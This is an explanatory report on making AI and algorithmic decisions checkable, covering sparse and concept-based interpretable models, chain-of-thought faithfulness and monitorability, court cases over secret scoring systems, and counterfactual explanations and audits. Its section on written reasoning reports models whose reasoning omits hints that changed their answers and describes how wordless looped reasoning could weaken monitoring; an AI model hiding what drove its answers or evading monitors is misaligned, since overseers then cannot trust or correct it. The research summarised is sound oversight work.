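The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which the model uses to choose the matching closing mark.

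Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood this circuit. But they examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

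*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights one at a time. This was not true of the dense models tested.

At equal size, a sparser model, meaning one with more weights set to zero, predicts text less well. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves both prediction and readability, but it requires more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

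This trade-off is partly due to hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in sparse models don't fit that pattern. Better software and training would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas large language models have billions.

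### Language models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs claims a much smaller loss in output quality. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The model has about eight billion weights and applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to text.

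According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report that followed in June, an automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts. The score for a possible token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{\top}W_y + \hat{u}^{\top}W_y + \epsilon^{\top}W_y$$

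Here $\hat{k}$ is the part made of named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the part made of unnamed concepts learned by the model on its own, ε is the remainder, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token. If the three parts contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the score is exactly 5. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each prediction.

The sum is exact, but it explains only the last step. It can show that "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score, but not how the billions of weights before that step led the model to apply the concept. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to the scores, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts.

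A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The formula partly addresses this concern, since changing a concept's activity changes the scores. Leakage is harder to rule out, because a concept may carry information that its name doesn't suggest. To prevent that, Guide Labs partly replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels early in training but phased this out by the end.

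The claim about training data is weaker than the announcement suggests. The model retrieves training passages that resemble its output, but a passage can resemble the output without having influenced it. Guide Labs says in its report that this retrieval is not a causal account.

Guide Labs trained two kinds of small language model with and without the concept module, and concluded that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount rather than one that grows with scale. But the concept library makes up about 89% of a model with ten million weights and only 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage, which exaggerates how quickly the concept models catch up as they grow. Steerling also used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments, so any estimate of its own performance loss is an extrapolation.

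Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs describes this as within about 10% of its peers, based on their overall average of 57.8%. Steerling beat the two weakest but was almost 16 percentage points behind the best. Its peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation and had different data and designs, so the gap may have little to do with transparency. The original release left out the training code, which makes the experiment harder for others to repeat.

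### Can people trust written reasoning?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Anyone can read it, and it needs no special architecture. It explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, so they add something to the prompt that could change the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25%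 of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still omit what caused the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer that X is larger than Y and then, when the question is reversed, that Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. R1's two results are compatible because the first test counts only answers that a hint had changed, while the second looks for biases in ordinary questions, which may be much rarer.

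A model's written reasoning can also be useful without being completely faithful. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is most informative when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps. For example, a model may need to write out a long calculation, but it can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down.

OpenAI measures monitorability, which is whether someone can infer a property of a model's behaviour from what they can see. In its tests, a second model reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint affected the answer. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of "yes" cases the second model gets right by the share of "no" cases it gets right. A model that gets 80% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases right scores 0.72, while one that always answers "yes" scores zero because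 it gets every "no" case wrong.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored a paper the previous year describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

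OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in ordinary conditions, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when both models wrote similar amounts at greater length, but it didn't always close. On some health questions, for example, a change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning made them seem unaffected.

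Astra did better than Sol when the reader could see only its actions and final answers. In some tests, Astra more often mentioned in its answers what had influenced them. But it generally scored lower than Sol when the reader could see everything.

### Does readable reasoning make a model worse?

The extra text takes more computation. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words, so some of the loss of readability may come from the model's greater ability. To recover that readability, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI suggested in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a developer could use a smaller model and have it reason for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but this approach takes more computation overall.

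Models can also reason without words. In a looped transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. A block of ten layers that runs four times does 40 layers' worth of processing but stores only ten layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. People cannot read the intermediate results of these loops, which are lists of numbers.

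Astra uses this method in part of its network. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the method's use to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Critics told Kahn they mainly worried that other companies would copy the method and take it further. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, since competitors can train their own models on it.

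OpenAI attributes the decrease mostly to shorter reasoning, so the tests don't show that the loops caused it. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the loops.

Wordless reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy either. Shibo Hao and colleagues tested it on a small language model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). On a logic task that involved searching through many possible steps, accuracy rose from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97.0% with wordless reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it fell from 42.9% to 34.1%. The wordless version needed far fewer steps on both. The evidence so far suggests that readable reasoning increases computation more consistently than it reduces accuracy.

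No study has yet compared a fully transparent language model with a frontier model at equal compute. Guide Labs compared small models at similar budgets, but only the models' last step was readable. Gao and colleagues made more of the computation readable, but their models were small and trained only on code. If their estimate held at larger scales, a sparse model trained with as much compute as a frontier model would only match a dense model trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute.

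## Why could people affected by opaque systems not test the outputs?

The best-known disputes over opaque systems involve technology much simpler than a language model. In several, the system was a conventional statistical formula that its owner kept secret, and in one it was a spreadsheet that added and subtracted dollar amounts.

To test an output, a person needs to know which facts the system used and how it turned them into a result. She also needs someone who can change the result if it is wrong. Suppose the bank with the three-rule list refuses a borrower because its records show two missed payments, when she missed only one. She can prove the mistake if she can see the record, but she also needs to see the rules to prove that it mattered, because one missed payment isn't enough for a refusal and none of the other rules applies to her. Without the rules, she can't answer a bank that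 claims it would have refused her anyway. Even with both, she can't get the refusal reversed if the clerk who hears her complaint has no authority to overrule the computer.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which is supposed to measure a teacher's effect on students' progress. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a statistical model called EVAAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and used the answer to place the teacher in one of five bands.

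Suppose a teacher's students fall three points short of average growth. If the standard error is 1.51, her index is −1.99 and she is rated "below", but if it is 1.49, her index is −2.01 and she gets the lowest rating, "well below". In 2012 the district set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, so she could lose her job over a difference that small.

The teachers' union sued in 2014. It argued that the secret calculation denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property (Education Week, 2017). SAS wouldn't show its code even to the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The union's expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

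Correcting a score was also difficult. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that the rerun might change everyone else's results. The court concluded that a teacher couldn't confirm her own score without the data behind all the others.

The court allowed the claim that SAS might have calculated a score wrongly under its own method, for example by using the wrong students' results. It relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed and could no longer be retested. The court dismissed the separate claim that the scores were a poor measure of teaching. It reasoned that the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods as long as they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal, which left teachers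 little chance of challenging the scoring method itself.

The case was settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. SAS kept its algorithm secret. The court had said that if a secret algorithm can't meet due process requirements, the public agency should drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

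The system was opaque mainly because of secrecy. But even if the code had been published, an individual teacher would also have needed test records for students across the state to check the outputs.

### Loomis and Rodriguez

COMPAS raised a similar problem in sentencing. Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

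On appeal, Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that other evidence contradicted the score. One answer recorded 12 previous arrests. If the true number had been ten, Loomis could have shown that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't have shown whether the error changed his score without knowing the weights. His expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

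Loomis also could not show that the score had affected his sentence, because the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. This problem would remain even if Northpointe published COMPAS in full, because the judge makes the final decision, and a defendant who fully understands the score may still not know how much weight the judge gave it.

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with each report, including one that nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to help. Judges learn from them that studies have "raised questions", but not how serious the questions are, and people tend to stay close to a number once they have seen it. Justice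 Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Loomis never identified an error in his report, but Glenn Rodriguez did. *Code of silence* (Wexler, 2017) recounts that Rodriguez was 16 when police arrested him over an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he was a model of rehabilitation. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the parole board turned him down because of a high COMPAS score. He discovered that one of the inputs was wrong, but he couldn't show how much it mattered because he didn't know its weight. He went back to the board the next year with the same faulty score. The board released him in 2017, but he had to persuade it to disregard the score when he should have been able to get it corrected.

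Secrecy was again the obstacle. If the formula had been published, Rodriguez could have recalculated his score with the right answer. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent mistakes, though. In at least one case, an error in a transparent scoring system led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program sets a yearly budget for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. In 2011 some of these adults found that their budgets had fallen by 20% or 30%. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the ACLU of Idaho, a civil-liberties group, asked the state how it had calculated the new figures. Officials told him it was a trade secret, he recalled in an interview for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). The ACLU sued in 2012, and within weeks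 the court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

The budget formula was a sum. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one woman. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which makes $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Anyone with the formula and a calculator could have checked the result, but the state had kept the formula secret, and its own staff didn't understand it. When Eppink questioned officials under oath about how they got from an assessment to a budget, each of them referred him to someone else.

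The ACLU's experts, who cost about $50,000, then examined how the state had built the formula. The state had started with records for 3,512 people, but its software could use only 733 of them, or 21%. (The court puts the loss at 66%, which is correct only if one excludes about 1,300 records that the state discarded first.) Some records had no matching Medicaid number, and one gave a person a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the formula would produce inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. When staff could still reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed.

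By the time of the ruling, the appeals process gave people little chance of getting a mistake corrected:

- Reviewers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused.
- Hearing officers had no power to change a budget.
- Participants couldn't use the assessment booklet as evidence, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. A few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

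The state's letters didn't help much either. In a passage quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, the judge complained that the letters listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which ones had.

In 2016 the court ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and the two sides settled. Getting the formula released took weeks, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reported in November 2025 that the state still hadn't introduced a fair replacement, more than nine years after the ruling. In 2023 the state was back in court over a confidential manual for a different assessment. Judge Candy Dale ruled that keeping it from recipients throughout the process was unconstitutional, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

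### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service couldn't tell them why. Other couples described similar experiences, and many people suspected that the algorithm discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' 2021 *Report on Apple Card Investigation* examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Spouses who share their finances can have very different credit histories, and the bank could identify the reasons for the decisions that customers had complained about. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

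The bank had reasons but hadn't communicated them well, and the couples couldn't have determined by themselves whether it had discriminated. A large gap between two people is weak evidence about how a lender treats women in general. Testing that requires comparing many women with men who have similar finances, using other people's records, which the regulator had the power to demand.

### Would a learned model have been harder to test?

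None of these cases was decided on a finding that a learned model was too complex to explain. Newer lawsuits involve software that is more likely to use machine learning, but they haven't settled whether its outputs can be explained. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to sue Workday together over their claim that its software for screening applications discriminates by age. The order didn't address whether anyone could explain the software's recommendations.

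The Idaho case suggests what a more complex model would change. If the state had used a random forest, disclosure wouldn't have shown a woman that her age reduced her budget by $3,190.68, because a forest has no fixed amount for age. That would be a loss, since she might want to dispute the deduction. But the experts could still have found the missing records, the lack of testing and the high share of budgets that staff raised on review. People could also have seen which answers the assessor had recorded about them. Most of the evidence that persuaded the court came from the data and the results, and would have been available with any model.

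### Rights in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two relevant rights. Under Article 22, a company generally may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means. It may do so if, for example, the person explicitly consents or a contract requires it, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals aren't binding, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether such a right existed.

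The word "solely" gives lenders an obvious way to avoid the rule. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan, the bureau can say that it didn't make the decision, while the bank may not know how the bureau calculated the score. A German loan applicant faced this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling doesn't help applicants when an employee considers the score among other evidence and makes a real decision.

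In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

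This ruling is more useful to a refused customer than a copy of a random forest would be. But it doesn't guarantee that she can verify the explanation, because the same company may both make the decision and explain it, while an authority keeps the details confidential.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated.

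The article's original start date was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may get little use from it before December 2027.

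France has had a more specific rule for public bodies since 2016. On request, they must tell a person which data an algorithm used, where the data came from and which operations the algorithm carried out. Where appropriate, they must also disclose the weights as applied to that person's case. The rule applies even when the algorithm only assists an official. Under a law like this, the woman in Idaho could have asked for the dollar amounts without a lawsuit.

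### Credit notices in the United States

American lenders have to explain why they refuse credit, whether they use a rule list or a neural network. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons, so they can't just say that the applicant failed their internal standards or scored too low. Notices usually give up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) points out that another law requires credit bureaus to tell consumers, on request, the key factors that lowered their scores.

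The notices help an applicant find wrong inputs. If a notice cites her card balances and she has none, she knows that something has gone wrong. But a notice needn't say how much each factor counted or how far her balances would have to fall for her to be approved. With an opaque model, the reasons listed may also depend on whether the lender used SHAP or another explanation method. The notices apply only to credit, so they would not have helped Rodriguez or the Houston teachers.

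### Objections to full disclosure

De Laat, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, starts from the position that everything should be public, including the data, the model and how people use it. He then considers four objections and makes a more limited proposal.

One objection to publishing training data is privacy. A bank would expose its past borrowers, and data brokers could collect and resell the records. De Laat would let individuals see their own entries and allow only oversight bodies to inspect the whole dataset. This restriction is sensible, but a Houston teacher would have to depend on the overseer because she could not check her score using only her own students' results.

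Another reason for secrecy is that people could game a published model. If tax inspectors announced that large charitable donations trigger an audit, tax evaders would stop making them, and donations would no longer help identify evaders. De Laat notes that gaming has costs and that people can't change some characteristics. Researchers have tried to build models that anticipate gaming, but he describes the early ones as only somewhat better than ordinary models. For now, he would keep models secret if people could game them, and give people a report on their own cases.

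How strong this objection is depends on the inputs. Loomis couldn't have reduced his number of past arrests even if he had read the formula, and the woman in Idaho couldn't have changed her age. A borrower who learns that missed payments count against her can respond by paying on time, which is what the bank wants. The objection is much stronger for fraud detection, where people can often hide a warning sign without changing the behaviour behind it.

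De Laat also worries that publishing a model could stigmatise people. If the public learned that a model treated membership of an ethnic group as a sign of risk, the news might reinforce prejudice. Secrecy would avoid that, but would also make it harder for the group's members to discover and challenge what the model was doing.

Companies object that disclosure would help their competitors. De Laat replies that open-source firms still compete, but he accepts that most companies won't be persuaded, and suggests showing the models to overseers who are bound to secrecy. A court can do something similar with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. According to the article about Rodriguez, companies often refuse to disclose details even under such an order. Competition is a weak reason to refuse, since the order is meant to keep the information from competitors.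 Public bodies could refuse to buy systems from companies that withhold details in this way.

Finally, disclosure may achieve little because even experts can't interpret many learned models. De Laat proposes using models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate, or at least adding explanations afterwards. The objection doesn't apply to Idaho's formula, which was easy to follow once the state released it. Even with a complex model, disclosure can reveal that the developers used bad data or never tested the results.

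De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should have full access and affected people should get explanations of their own cases. That would protect privacy and trade secrets, but it would work only if the overseers looked for mistakes. Houston never verified its teachers' scores, and Idaho never checked how many people had received inadequate budgets. In both places, the people affected exposed the problems by going to court and hiring their own experts. An oversight scheme that excluded such experts could leave similar problems undiscovered.

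## What helps a person find an error in an output?

Few people who suspect a mistake in a loan refusal can afford to sue and hire an expert, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to find errors. Most of these don't require anyone to follow the model's calculation. Researchers have also tested whether seeing more of a model helps people notice when it is wrong.

### Counterfactual explanations

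Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by telling people what would have changed it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

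To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the altered application $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the real application and $y'$ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises missing that output, and $d$ measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For a neural network, the search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the application and keeps the weights fixed.

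The distance needs a common scale for income, debts and everything else. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose five past borrowers earned 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 thousand dollars. The median is 40, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. If the same borrowers had debts of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60 thousand, the MAD for debts is 5. A $10,000 change in income then counts as much as a $5,000 change in debts.

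A hypothetical model subtracts debts from income, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 10, so the bank refuses her.

| Change to her application | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Income up by 15 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Debts down by 15 | 25 | 3 |
| Income up by 7.5 and debts down by 7.5 | 25 | 2.25 |

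The program picks the higher income. If λ were only 0.001, the penalty for leaving the application unchanged would be 0.001 × 15² = 0.225, which is less than 1.5, so the program would change nothing. With λ at 0.1, the program raises her income by 14.5, and with λ at 1, by 14.95.

### What a counterfactual can leave out

All three changes in the table would get her the loan, and the bank chooses which one to put in its letter. That choice can affect whether she notices an error in the bank's record. Suppose she owes $2,000 but a clerk typed $20,000. With the right figure, she would score 28 and get the loan. If the letter says debts of $5,000 would have been low enough, she will know something is wrong. If it says an income of $45,000 would have been high enough, that is also true, but it gives her no reason to ask about her debts.

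Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will lead people to discover inaccurate data, and they suggest offering several varied ones, which would help here. But the bank has little reason to send the most revealing ones unless a law requires it.

The distance measure also affects the answer. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The table shows what the program calculated he would have needed for an average prediction.

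| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Differences divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Nobody can get 8.4 on the usual four-point scale. The other two answers are possible, and a university could send either.

For the two black students in the example, the program also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues point out that this change shows the prediction depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The white students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, although the same network used race in their predictions too.

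A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant changes jobs to earn $45,000, a model that counts time in the current job may still reject her application. A counterfactual can also be true of a bad model. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. She might not trust him if he had a different star sign, but that doesn't make him trustworthy.

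### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

An outside audit can test whether a model's outputs were right. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of another arrest.

| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
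|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

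Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones had a new arrest. Both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 how the figures are connected:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the share of people with no new arrest who got a medium or high score, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest who got a low one. PPV, Northpointe's measure, is the share of medium and high scores that were followed by a new arrest. The overall rearrest rate, $p$, was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When $p$ differs between groups and predictions are imperfect, a useful score can't have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both. So the dispute was about which kind of equality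 a court should want, and neither side's figures could settle that. Both sides also relied on arrest data, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes.

ProPublica also examined whether race affected the scores themselves. It fitted a regression and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. Rudin criticised this regression as a misleading surrogate.

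Such a regression can find an effect of race even when the score doesn't depend on race, as an example with invented numbers shows. ProPublica sorted ages into three bands, the youngest being under 25. Suppose that a score depends only on age, and that it is 8 for people aged 18 to 20 and 6 for those aged 21 to 24. If three-quarters of the black defendants under 25 are 18 to 20, but only a quarter of the white ones are, the average score is 7.5 for the black defendants and 6.5 for the white ones. A regression that includes only the age band would attribute the difference to race. The same error could occur with COMPAS if, as Rudin, Wang and Coker concluded, its score doesn't depend on age in a simple way.

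### From a group to one person

COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 805 black defendants who had no new arrest. If it had done so at the same rate as for white defendants with no new arrest, the number would have been about 421. The audit therefore points to about 384 extra mistakes, but nobody can tell which of the 805 people they affected.

None of the 805 can prove from the audit that his own score was wrong either. In his group, 37% of the people with medium or high scores had no new arrest, so the risk of a man who stays out of trouble could still have been correctly calculated at 63%. He also can't use his good behaviour as evidence at sentencing, because the judge sentences him before anyone knows what he will do.

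A legislature could use ProPublica's figures to ban the tool, and a court could use them to change how judges treat a score. A defendant who thinks his own score is wrong still needs his answers and the formula to check it. But for finding systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are better than explanations of individual decisions. That is why a regulator had to test the suspicion about the Apple Card.

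### Contesting an output without understanding it

The philosopher Walmsley (2020) tentatively suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that people should at least be able to challenge a system's outputs when nobody can make its inner workings transparent. Developers could design training so that people's corrections change the model, and organisations could include a way to challenge outputs in their procedures.

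People have corrected or withdrawn systems after finding errors in their outputs. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". It now offers both translations. Amazon scrapped an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing words associated with women.

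The examples differ in how easily a person can find the error, which matters for his proposal. Anyone who reads Turkish can see that the translation adds something. But a woman whom Amazon's tool marked down would have seen only her own rejection, and she would have needed other people's CVs and results to find the pattern. The right to object does little for someone who has no grounds for an objection, as Loomis found when he disputed his COMPAS score.

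Walmsley accepts part of this. He says that people who want to balance fairness against accuracy need to know how much a characteristic such as race contributes to a decision, which again requires transparency. Contestability would be a better substitute for transparency if, once an applicant objected, the bank had to justify its refusal to someone who could reverse it. Idaho's hearing officers lacked that power.

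### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Someone who can't see a rule may also suspect that its owner bends it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes that organisations prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied the same one to everybody. Cryptography lets them prove this without publishing the rule.

The bank first commits to its rule. It feeds the rule and a long random number into a hash function, which is a program that turns any text into a short string of characters. The bank then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank can't in practice find another rule that produces the same string. The bank commits to each applicant's data in the same way.

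For every decision, the bank then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that result. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule. An analogy is proving to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours is always right, but a bluffer would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Correct answers convince the friend that the balls differ without telling him which is red. Proofs about computer programs use algebra instead, but also rely on random challenges that a false claim is very unlikely to pass.

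These proofs take far more computation than the decisions themselves, which long limited them to small models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In *ExpProof* (2025), Chhavi Yadav and colleagues showed how a company can prove it calculated a LIME explanation properly from its committed model. A bank that had to provide such a proof couldn't make up a more flattering explanation afterwards.

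A proof of this kind would have been useful in Houston, where teachers had no way to check that SAS had followed its own method. It would not have shown whether the method was a good measure of teaching or whether SAS had results for the right students. Likewise, the bank could prove that it had applied its rule correctly to a recorded debt of $20,000 even though the applicant owes only $2,000.

### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

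Rule lists and published weights are supposed to help people catch mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. To participants, the model appeared to use either two features or eight.

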